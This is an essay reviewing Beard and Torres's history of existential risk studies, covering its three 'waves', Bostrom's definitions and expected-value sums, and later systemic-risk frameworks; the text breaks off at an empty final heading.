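# "Ripples on the Great Sea of Life": Beard and Torres's history of existential risk studies

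## The paper, its terms and the ideas before 2002

Existential risk studies is the academic study of how humanity might die out, or suffer another disaster from which it could never recover, and of what people can do about it. The field is young. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. The cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide the field's history into three "waves", each with its own idea of what the danger is and why it matters, and criticise all three.

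The central term, "existential risk", comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which Bostrom wrote before FHI existed. He sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local group or everybody. A risk is endurable in intensity if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

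Under the second half of that definition, people could live on in comfort and still have suffered an existential disaster, if they had permanently lost the chance to become something much greater. But Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser term than existential risk. It means a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity survives. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in its *Written evidence (RSK0063)* to the British Parliament, counted the Black Death as a global catastrophe. Existential catastrophes allow no meaningful recovery, so there are no examples in history. Beard and Torres call the field "existential risk studies" (ERS), one of several names in use, to match neighbouring fields such as futures studies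 and disaster studies.

### Two versions and two authors

*Ripples on the great sea of life* first appeared in 2020 as a preprint by Beard and Torres, which Torres signed as Phil Torres. They republished it on 3 September 2024 as the opening chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which Beard edited with Tom Hobson. The summaries of the two versions describe the three waves in nearly the same words. The 2020 abstract dates worry about human extinction to the 19th century, and the 2024 one dates it to the "latter 19th century". The word "latter" looks like a slip, since the chapter itself starts with a novel from 1805.

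According to a headnote in the anthology, the chapter covers events only up to 2020. This fits the chapter's details, since it gives the world's population as 7.8 billion and the latest Doomsday Clock setting it mentions is from 2020. The endnotes, however, cite an essay Torres published in 2021 and a book from 2023. The chapter is therefore best read as a view from 2020 with some later references added.

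Both authors have worked in the field. Beard is a philosopher and a senior research associate at CSER. Torres trained in philosophy and neuroscience and took a doctorate at Hannover in 2023, according to Data & Society's *Émile P. Torres*. Torres was also a visiting researcher at CSER in 2019, according to Goodpods' *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019). They place themselves "squarely within" the third wave, so they have a stake in how the history portrays it. They say they aim to explain why the field took shape when it did and to help its members think more critically about their own work.

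### What a wave is

Beard and Torres use "wave" to mean a paradigm in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's sense, which they take to be a set of concepts and practices. They distinguish waves by how researchers define their key terms, what values motivate them, how they classify risks, and what methods they use.

Beard and Torres use these tests to identify three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The second came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Researchers in the third wave draw on fields such as disaster studies and environmental science, and study how whole systems fail.

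Beard and Torres qualify their scheme in two ways. Waves are not social groups or schools of thought, since many scholars have moved between them and might not report any great change of mind. Nor does a later wave replace an earlier one, whereas for Kuhn a scientific revolution consists in replacing one paradigm with another. Beard and Torres hope that claims which look contradictory will turn out to be complementary views of a single problem, and that seeing this will hold the field together as it grows more diverse.

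### The title

The title also comes from Bostrom. In 2002 he explained why people have no good instincts for existential risk. Humans learned to handle danger by trial and error, from earthquakes, droughts, Chernobyl, two world wars, the plague and AIDS, but trial and error is no use against a disaster that can happen only once. "Tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected", he wrote, for humankind as a whole they are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In his view, they had not much changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the fate of the species.

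Beard and Torres begin by borrowing Bostrom's phrase "ripples on the great sea of life". Today's dangers are so large, they write, that past tragedies are ripples beside them, and they ask how people who have known only ripples could stop a tidal wave. Bostrom made the same point about experience, and they don't distance themselves from it in the main text, though they cite Torres's 2021 essay against longtermism in an endnote. Seventeen pages later they use the phrase again, this time for a way of weighing disasters. If the future could hold an astronomical number of enhanced descendants, then wars, famines and genocides hardly count, and all that matters is whether something prevents that future. Earlier writers on extinction, by contrast, had worried about the dying and the lives lost.

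As a reading of Bostrom's words this is fair, since the total of suffering and happiness is one of the reasons Bostrom gives. It is a bit hard on the passage, though. Beard and Torres leave out the clause about the people affected, and they put famines and genocides among the ripples when neither is on Bostrom's list. (The Second World War is, so the difference is smaller than it looks.)

Torres made the point much more forcefully in a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, which was announced in a post with the same title. In *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, Haydn Belfield agreed that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were right, but argued that they do not apply to newer statements of longtermism, especially the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

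### Why human extinction was a late idea

Stories about the end of the world are about as old as writing. Beard and Torres mention the Mesopotamian flood myth, in which two humans live through the flood. In religious tellings humanity nearly always carries on somehow, on Earth, in an afterlife or through a cycle of rebirth. An existential catastrophe is irreversible, and it comes about through the laws of nature and not by a god's decision. They give four reasons why hardly anybody worried about such a thing until recently:

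- Scientists mostly denied that any species could go extinct, until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that huge bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons.
- People thought of humans as separate from the rest of nature, at least until Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859).
- Religious accounts of humanity's fate had the subject to themselves until the 19th century, and an "Age of Atheism" began only in the 1960s.
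- Until the second half of the 20th century scientists agreed on nothing that could kill everybody, apart from the second law of thermodynamics, by which the universe slowly runs down.

An endnote on the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick illustrates the last of these. Sidgwick called human extinction the greatest of conceivable crimes, but he was considering only extinction caused by a universal refusal to have children.

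Beard and Torres refer readers to the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan for more on the four reasons, but Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, dates the turn earlier, to the Enlightenment. Before then, Moynihan argues, people could not conceive of a species disappearing for good, because they assumed that nature contains every possible kind of being and that the cosmos is fundamentally moral. Geology, the study of populations and the mathematics of probability then laid the foundations for modern research. The earlier date fits the literature better, since novelists and poets were imagining the end of humanity half a century before Darwin's book. The four reasons therefore explain only why the worry stayed rare.

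### Poets and novelists

In Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's novel *Le Dernier Homme* (1805), infertility thins out the human race. Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) pictures a lifeless Earth, and was probably influenced by the after-effects of Mount Tambora's eruption the year before. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague and other disasters kill everyone but the narrator in the late 21st century. After physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics in the early 1850s, writers began to imagine a slower end. The traveller in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) goes 30 million years ahead and finds a cold, dark, nearly dead world. Samuel Butler had already written about catastrophe caused by autonomous machines in an 1863 essay.

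Some of these writers also made proposals. Byron reportedly wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Wells argued in 1902 that scientists could build an ordered picture of the future, much as geologists had done for the past. Beard and Torres trace the academic field of futures studies to his work of those years.

Beard and Torres complain that storytellers pick catastrophes that make good reading over likely ones, which they call "good-story bias", a term from Bostrom. Bostrom used it slightly differently, for a bias in the audience, whose sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels. Hardly any films show humankind going extinct suddenly and without warning, because that wouldn't be much fun to watch, so people underestimate how likely such an ending is. To correct for this, Bostrom proposed moving some probability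 from the dramatic scenarios to the boring ones.

Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, are equally suspicious of present-day thinking about risk. The flood story has a single disaster, an outside force, human guilt and a forewarned survivor. They see the same pattern in talk of climate change as a punishment, in plans for bunkers and island refuges, and in the scenario of a hastily built AI that eliminates its makers. Slow damage from inside a society's own systems makes a worse story, and they expect it will never hold people's attention in the same way.

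### Scientists who raised the alarm

Scientists began to take the fear seriously with the atomic bomb. Some of the bomb's builders worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, an idea that physicists soon dismissed. Bostrom still counts the first test as the first human-made existential risk because, in his view, a risk depends on what people know at the time.

Radioactivity worried scientists for longer. The geneticist Hermann Muller had found that radiation causes mutations, and in 1955 he joined Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others in a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, killing a few people suddenly and most through slow disease. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have worked for nuclear disarmament since 1957. Veterans of the bomb project had already founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*,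 whose Doomsday Clock was first set at seven minutes to midnight. Environmental warnings followed in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which was about pesticides, Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sun. Three years later the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a similar effect of nuclear war, a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and causes harvests to fail around the world. Before the journal *Science* published the study, Sagan told readers of the magazine *Parade* that human extinction was a real possibility. Many scientists still doubted that global catastrophes had ever happened, until the rediscovery of the Chicxulub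 crater in Mexico settled the question in 1990.

Beard and Torres call the scientists' way of working the "etiological approach". A researcher sorts risks by their main direct cause, such as asteroids or AI, traces the steps from cause to catastrophe, and looks for a step to interrupt. Nuclear winter is the model case, in which war leads to firestorms, then soot, then famine. The approach gave the early field a clear research programme. But they think it works only when a disaster can happen in one or a few ways, each simple enough to model.

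Beard and Torres also think that, in the terms of disaster studies, the scientists focused on the hazard (the harmful event) and neglected vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (the contact between the two). Some scientists opposed civil defence or famine relief, partly because they doubted these measures would work and partly because protection might weaken the case for removing the danger. Beard and Torres find the doubts justifiable but think the stance suits a campaigner better than someone who has to manage a risk.

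Beard and Torres's criticism that the scientists relied on simple causal chains fits nuclear winter but applies poorly to *The Limits to Growth*, which modelled how trends in population, consumption, pollution and technology would interact over a century. Beard and Torres themselves credit it with the first global systems models. They say only that the scientists' frameworks are "usually" simplistic, but this is a large exception, because they later present systems thinking as the distinguishing feature of the third wave.

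By the early 2000s the list of threats included AI, biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. Rees discussed them in *Our Final Century* (2003) and put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at about 50%. Beard and Torres judge this estimate to be "of little scientific or academic value", though they accept that it drew attention to the subject. They don't say why it has little value, but presumably it is because nobody can show how the number follows from the evidence. If so, the same objection applies to an estimate by Bostrom that they pass over. He wrote in 2002 that to put the probability of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and called this a subjective opinion. He gave more argument than Rees did, some of it based on the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, but none of it yields 25%, so if Rees's estimate has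 little scientific value, Bostrom's does not have much more.

### Why the history starts in 2002

Beard and Torres nonetheless date the field from Bostrom's paper. Bostrom, then in the philosophy department at Yale, had presented an early version in 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom asked for comments on the draft and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. Bostrom complained in the published version that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks.

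The obvious alternatives for the starting date are Rees's book, which came out a year too late, and *The End of the World* (1996) by the philosopher John Leslie, which is harder to rule out. Beard and Torres give two reasons for preferring Bostrom. He treated existential risk as a whole, while earlier writers had tended to study particular threats. He also extended the concern beyond extinction and the collapse of civilisation to anything that would keep humanity from fulfilling its potential.

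The claim about treating the risks as a whole is weak. Isaac Asimov had surveyed a range of possible catastrophes in a 1979 book. Leslie had discussed many of the same dangers as Bostrom, who called Leslie's book "excellent" and referred readers to it for more detail on some of the extinction scenarios.

The claim about potential is stronger. Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit had both argued in the 1980s that extinction would be so bad because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, but they were still writing about extinction. Bostrom grouped extinction with futures in which people survive, perhaps with very advanced technology, but fall far short of what they might have become.

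The date therefore depends on Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which reflects the hope that humanity will become posthuman. That was the potential he had in mind, and his 2002 paper counts never developing the necessary technology as an existential disaster in itself. A history that starts with that paper treats transhumanists as the field's founders, and would have had to open differently if it had started with Leslie.

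## The first two waves: transhumanism and longtermism

Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's concern with lost potential to two moral views, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, counting people who would not otherwise exist. So they think a bigger population is better, other things being equal, if the extra people have lives worth living. Not every utilitarian agrees. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

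Beard and Torres define utilitarianism loosely. They write that an act is right if and only if it "increases" total well-being, which would make it right to cheer up a friend even when you could have saved a life instead. Utilitarians actually require the most well-being possible, as Bostrom (2003) does in *Astronomical Waste* when he writes "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" The difference matters because the argument goes on to conclude that humanity is obliged to fill the universe with happy people, and only a duty to maximise could create that obligation.

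Transhumanism adds the claim that people with radically enhanced minds and bodies could live far better than anyone does now. In his "Letter from Utopia", Bostrom wrote as a posthuman who has read every human library in an instant and has no human words for its own happiness. A transhumanist community formed in the late 1980s and 1990s, helped by the internet. Some members, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to hasten a "Singularity", when machine intelligence would change human life beyond recognition.

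The same technologies could also do enormous harm. A gene-editing tool might slow ageing or help someone build a deadlier germ. In 2000 the technologist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research. Transhumanists could hardly agree, since that would have meant giving up the posthuman future as well. Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up protective ones such as vaccines and slowing down weapons. Beard and Torres think the field grew out of this dilemma, because its founders needed to learn how to develop dangerous technologies safely.

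Yudkowsky's own institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a good example, though Beard and Torres wrongly date its founding to 2005. One of their endnotes cites a publication of the institute from 2001. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, and the earlier date fits their story better. In 2005 it moved to Silicon Valley and turned to the dangers of AI, which may explain the mistake.

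### Counting future people

How much is at stake depends on how many people there could be. Sagan had reckoned on 500 trillion if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. Bostrom looked beyond Earth, to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people (10¹⁰) could live around each, then

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people.

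If a life lasts about a century, that makes 10²³ lives per century, or more than ten trillion for every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster. This was Bostrom's cautious estimate. If people instead used each star's energy to run computers that simulate human minds, he put the figure at 10³⁸ lives per century.

Beard and Torres also cite the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković's figure of 10⁴⁶ when they sum up what the first wave wanted. Bostrom had set that figure aside. It assumes that a civilisation could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

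Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

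### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom classified existential disasters by how they cut short the path to a good posthuman future:

- A **bang** is sudden extinction, through an accident or a deliberate act. Examples are nuclear war, an engineered virus and an asteroid.
- In a **crunch** people survive but never become posthuman. They might exhaust the resources they need to rebuild after a collapse, or a world government might stop technological progress for good.
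- In a **shriek** some kind of posthuman world arises, but a very narrow one. One person's mind, copied into a computer and rapidly improved, might take over and impose its own tastes on everybody.
- A **whimper** is a slow decline after posthumanity has begun. Competition might favour beings that work without pause, until nobody is left who does anything worthwhile for its own sake.

Three of the four definitions mention posthumanity, so much of the scheme is irrelevant to anyone who doesn't care about becoming posthuman. The scheme is also of limited help in preventing a disaster, since the same cause can appear under two headings. For example, a badly programmed superintelligence could produce a bang or a shriek. Within each heading Bostrom went back to listing causes, and Beard and Torres say the first wave largely kept the earlier scientists' etiological approach.

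Bostrom used the scheme to derive a rule he called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb, because there are other moral aims. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, so the worst case is always that everyone dies soon, and a follower of maximin should just enjoy the time left.

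### The doomsday argument

The first wave's new method was anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that the reasoner exists at a particular place and time. The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which Leslie defended at length. Leslie asks readers to reason as if they were picked at random from all the humans who will ever live. Beard and Torres put the number born so far at 60 to 100 billion and compare two possible eventual totals, 200 billion and 100 trillion.

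The chance of picking the 100 billionth human at random is one in 200 billion if 200 billion people ever live, and one in 100 trillion if 100 trillion do. Being the 100 billionth human is therefore evidence for the shorter future by 500 to one. Someone who started out thinking the longer future a thousand times more likely should still think it twice as likely, but everyone should now think the shorter future more likely than they did before.

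Beard and Torres say that such arguments are widely accepted in the field but met with scepticism outside it. They present Bostrom as a supporter, citing his 1999 article, which called the doomsday argument "alive and kicking". But in the 2002 paper from which they date the field, Bostrom wrote that the argument might be sound in theory but that applying it to humanity "would be a mistake", because some of its conditions don't hold. He put more trust in his simulation argument, according to which either almost no civilisation like ours becomes posthuman, or almost no posthumans run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in one.

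### Did transhumanism narrow the field?

Beard and Torres conclude that few people share the first wave's goals, and that most would think the field absurd if they heard that its aim was to conquer nature and create 10⁴⁶ posthumans. That doesn't make the goals wrong, they say, but it confined researchers to a handful of technological risks and made it harder for them to work with others. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint about a single "techno-utopian approach" that covers the first two waves.

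The best reply is that much of the case doesn't depend on the goals. Bostrom argued that people who care about friendship, character or beauty should also regret the loss of a huge future, so long as they think that more of these goods is better and don't heavily discount the future. Many of the measures he had recommended in 2002, including tracking asteroids, watching for epidemics and stockpiling medicines, can also be justified without hopes for a cosmic future. He thought that more spending against epidemics would probably be worthwhile even if existential risk were ignored.

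It is also unclear whether transhumanism caused the narrowing. Bostrom tentatively ranked nanotechnology first among bangs, the shutdown of a simulated universe third and runaway global warming last. But he stressed technology mainly because humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years and have no such record with their own inventions. Someone who doesn't want to become posthuman could accept that reasoning, and Rees, who was not a founder of this wave, worried about many of the same technologies. The point about allies is more convincing, because Bostrom wanted international agreements, which are hard to get for a purpose that most people find bizarre. However, Beard and Torres offer no survey of what the public thinks.

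### Effective altruism and longtermism

The second wave dropped the commitment to transhumanism. It came out of effective altruism (EA), which Beard and Torres trace to several blogs and to Giving What We Can, a group that Ord co-founded after deciding to give away much of his income. Ord was partly inspired by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that people have as strong a duty to help a stranger 10,000 miles away as to save someone drowning in front of them. Effective altruists began with global poverty and later took up factory farming and the far future.

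Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how important each problem is, how neglected it is and how tractable it is (how much difference extra work would make), so they may not put the biggest problem first. According to Beard and Torres, many longtermists put AI safety ahead of nuclear war and climate change because so few people were working on it that each extra researcher or dollar might achieve more. They did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe.

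Longtermists apply the same test to the future as a whole. They argue that governments and businesses neglect it, that people can do something about it, at the least by preventing extinction, and that it matters enormously because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Beard and Torres say that the philosopher Nick Beckstead named this view "longtermism" in a 2013 doctoral thesis. The thesis is certainly about this view, but the word may well be later. The thesis has "the far future" in its title, and the earliest title in the chapter's endnotes to include "longtermism" is from October 2017.

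Beard and Torres distinguish waves partly by how researchers classify risks, but they describe no new classification for the second wave. Researchers did change how they set priorities, which they now based on expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 100 lives. The probabilities can be personal degrees of belief, revised as evidence comes in, so researchers felt able to put numbers on risks they knew little about. They surveyed experts, built simple models, or weighed the evidence and gave their best guess.

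### Bostrom's sum

The most famous calculation of this kind is from a paper Bostrom published in 2013, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He estimated that a technologically mature civilisation could produce at least 10⁵² lives. Suppose the estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, and that somebody can cut existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

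10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom himself gave a different answer, writing that the reduction would be "worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which Beard and Torres quote without comment. That is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰, lives. In the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader got 10³⁰ instead, and another confirmed that Bostrom's figure was too low by a factor of ten billion. (The chapter starts from 10⁵⁴ years of life, which gives the same result if a life lasts a hundred years.) The error doesn't weaken Bostrom's case, since the correct figure is even larger, but it suggests that people repeated the sentence more often than they checked it.

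Effective altruists noticed that such calculations can go wrong. Yudkowsky described "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims they can create or prevent immense suffering and asks for something in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the threat is big enough, even a tiny chance that it is real outweighs what you would lose by giving in.

### A new definition, and fates worse than extinction

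In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord redefined "existential catastrophe" in terms of expected value. They considered a world that falls under a global tyranny from which it will probably never escape. Bostrom's definition requires the disaster to be permanent, so if the tyranny eventually collapsed and humanity regained its potential, it would not count as an existential catastrophe, however unlikely escape had seemed.

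Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under tyranny is worth nothing, and humanity would have a 10% chance of escaping a tyranny. If tyrants take over, expected value falls from 100 to 10, which is a catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. An escape would raise expected value back to 100, and they called this kind of event a "eucatastrophe", a word borrowed from J. R. R. Tolkien. Beard and Torres describe the case as a tyranny that oppresses people for a time and then collapses, but they omit the odds of escape, which are the important part.

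Under the new definition, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whose probabilities are used, and people may disagree about whose to use. Greaves (2024) discusses this problem in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, along with the choice between defining such catastrophes by lost expected value and by lost potential. Greaves suggests that the two are equivalent once "potential" is properly understood.

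Thinking in terms of value also drew attention to outcomes that are worse than nothing. Some effective altruists argued for prioritizing "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Beard and Torres imagine posthumans who settle the universe and reach a stable, technologically mature state, but whose world contains far more suffering than happiness. They say this looks like an okay outcome under Maxipok.

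That is unfair to Bostrom, who defined shrieks partly by how little they contain of what is desirable, and noted that the worst of them would be "worse than worthless". Such a world would surely count as a disaster. Maxipok has a different weakness, which is that people following it would try to make disaster less likely without considering how bad each disaster would be. Given a choice between a 10% risk of painless extinction and a 9% risk of endless torment, a strict follower of the rule would choose the 9% risk of torment.

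### The money and its effects

Beard and Torres think EA's most significant contribution may have been resources. Effective altruists supported FHI and MIRI, and helped to found CSER, the Future of Life Institute (2014) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). They also backed policy groups working on nuclear weapons, health security and new technology. In 2018 Greaves, who had moved into ethics from the philosophy of physics to have more impact, set up the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. The chapter gives no amounts, but Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020.

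Beard and Torres think that effective altruists with longtermist views might have made up a significant majority of the field by the time they wrote. They worry that critics may have kept quiet for fear of driving money elsewhere. They admit in an endnote that such claims are hard to verify, and they point to one possible case, Simon Knutsson's allegations, but take no position on whether these are true. The worry is reasonable in a small field with few funders, but their evidence is thin, and they don't show that anybody held back.

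### Can the sum be right?

Their other criticism is about ethics. Many people reject the impersonal outlook of EA, in which a possible person in the far future counts as much as a neighbour. Beard and Torres quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who thought it would demand "impersonal, ruthless decision-making". They add that one could turn Bostrom's sum against him, as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. Spelled out, it has four premises:

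1. People should choose the act with the greatest expected value.
2. The value of an outcome is the total well-being in it, and possible future lives count as much as present ones.
3. There is at least a 1% chance that humanity, if it avoids disaster, will produce 10⁵² lives.
4. Some act open to people now would cut the risk of disaster by 10⁻²⁰.

It follows that this act is better than saving a billion people from certain death. If that is absurd, at least one premise must be false, though we can't tell which from the argument alone. A longtermist can accept the conclusion and say that human intuitions are unreliable for numbers this large. Someone who thinks it is reckless to stake so much on tiny chances will reject the first premise, and Narveson would reject the second.

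In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) grants the first two premises but disputes the numbers. He examines a more modest calculation of Bostrom's, which assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, so cutting the risk of losing them by 10⁻⁸ saves 10⁸ lives in expectation. But this has to be the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Ord puts the risk for the present century at one in six. Cutting the cumulative risk by 10⁻⁸ may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

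*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) shows the difficulty more clearly with a simple model. Suppose every century of human life has the same value and carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect only four more centuries' worth of value. Halving the risk in this century alone raises the chance of surviving it by ten percentage points. Since surviving it is worth five centuries, the gain is half a century's worth of value, which is large but not astronomical. Halving a 2% risk is worth exactly the same, because the longer expected future offsets the smaller reduction in risk.

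The gain becomes astronomical again if humanity will be very safe once it gets through the next few centuries. Ord and others believe it will be, but Thorstad thinks this is probably false. So longtermists who accept high estimates of present risk also need a reason to expect the risk to fall soon and stay low, and Bostrom's calculation doesn't provide one.

Longtermists also reply that people can worry about extinction without accepting the sum or utilitarianism. Beard and Torres largely agree, saying that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn letting humanity die out. Even a 1% chance of everyone dying this century means 78 million expected deaths in a world of 7.8 billion people. That is a good reason to study the subject, but it doesn't give it priority over everything else. Bostrom made this point in 2003 about people who care only about those who will exist anyway, and who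 don't expect anyone now alive to see humanity settle the stars. On their view, extinction would shorten each living person's life by about 40 years on average. He put this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that for them preventing extinction should be "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

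## The third wave, and whether the division holds

Researchers in the third wave think that a global catastrophe would probably come from several things going wrong together, so they study both the shock and the state of the world when it arrives. Beard and Torres trace this approach partly to the field's growth, which attracted people from the earth and life sciences, disaster studies and public policy. In the systems these researchers study, feedback can turn a small change into a very large one, and looking for one main cause doesn't help much.

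In an early example from 2014, Seth Baum, who had founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh combined existential risk with "planetary boundaries", a set of proposed safe limits on human pressure on the environment. They asked how far global systems could change before humanity could no longer adapt. Irreversible loss is nearly impossible below some level of change and nearly certain above some higher level, so it matters where those levels lie. Beard and Torres call the framework important but underdeveloped.

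The third wave has no agreed goal to replace maximising future value. Its members mostly concentrate on present dangers, and one of their rules for ranking risks is to prioritise those that already exist. Some also question beliefs that earlier researchers took for granted, such as that somebody will eventually build every important technology, or that settling space would make humanity safe. They also use looser terms. Many write simply of "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse", or prefer the term "global catastrophic risk". One proposed threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of about a tenth of the world's population.

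### Sexy and unsexy risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher who also campaigns on population, complained in 2019 that the field studied almost nothing but "sexy" risks. These fit neatly into existing disciplines, strike within hours or at most a few years, and come from technology, which flatters people's ideas of human ingenuity. (The third feature doesn't always hold. Asteroid impacts are on Beard and Torres's list of examples, and nobody invented asteroids.)

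Kuhlemann's "unsexy" risks include topsoil loss, overfishing, freshwater scarcity and overpopulation. They cut across disciplines and build up so slowly that people come to see the damage as normal. They result from having children and earning a living, and people resist the limits on personal freedom that might control the risks.

This rests on a view about why extinction would be bad. Parfit had argued that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is far greater than the difference between 1% and 99%, because only the death of everyone is certain to end human history. Kuhlemann counts the harm to "living, breathing human beings", not the lost future. In a world of 7.8 billion people, going from 1% to 99% dead adds about 7.6 billion deaths, while going from 99% to 100% adds 78 million. On Kuhlemann's view, there is therefore little reason to put extinction in a separate category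 or to neglect disasters that would leave survivors.

This is as definite an ethical position as Bostrom's. The third wave is pluralist as a group, but its members needn't be.

### Systems, spread and supervolcanoes

In 2018 Shahar Avin and five colleagues at CSER, among them an ecologist, a disaster lawyer and Rees, proposed a scheme for classifying global catastrophes by three things that contribute to them:

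- **A critical system fails.** The scheme has seven levels of system, each depending on those below it. At the bottom are physical conditions such as a bearable temperature, and at the top are social and technical systems such as food, health and security.
- **The harm spreads around the world.** It may travel through the air, through networks that people have built, or by copying itself, as viruses and computer malware do.
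- **People fail to prevent or limit it.** The causes range from one person's biases, through mistrust between people and rigid institutions, to poor coordination between institutions.

A regional famine involves the failure of a critical system, but it doesn't threaten humanity unless something spreads it. The scheme also shows what different disasters have in common. Volcanic dust, debris from an asteroid and soot from burning cities all spread through the air and could ruin harvests, so a way to grow food without much sunlight would help against all three. A researcher who studied each cause separately could easily miss this shared remedy.

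In the same year, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who work on disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, borrowed the distinction between hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Beard and Torres illustrate it with a supervolcano. The eruption is the hazard, the loss of sunlight is the exposure, and the worldwide failure of agriculture is the vulnerability.

The example makes the idea look less original than it is. Eruption, darkness and famine form a simple causal chain, almost exactly like the one for nuclear winter that Beard and Torres use to illustrate the etiological approach. Another problem is that crop failure is a result, whereas Liu, Lauta and Maas define vulnerabilities as weaknesses within human systems. The world's dependence on outdoor harvests would be a better example of a vulnerability.

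Their distinction is more useful where the hazard is small. Past civilisations, they point out, sometimes fell to modest shocks because they were already fragile, so a risk can be existential even when the hazard is not. *Democratising Risk* gives a good modern example. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, and a war or a solar flare then stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming that the particles had masked would return very quickly. Spraying doesn't look like a global catastrophe by itself, and the harm from interrupting it would depend on how much warming the particles had been masking.

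*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work with a framework for how features of the global system as a whole add to the risk of catastrophe. Anders Sandberg, formerly of FHI, is a co-author, so the approach has spread beyond the people and places where it began. But Arnscheidt and colleagues also found that research on systemic risk was still only weakly connected to research on worst-case outcomes, more than a decade after Baum and Handoh's paper. This suggests that the third wave had made less headway than a reader of the chapter might suppose.

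### Hard cases

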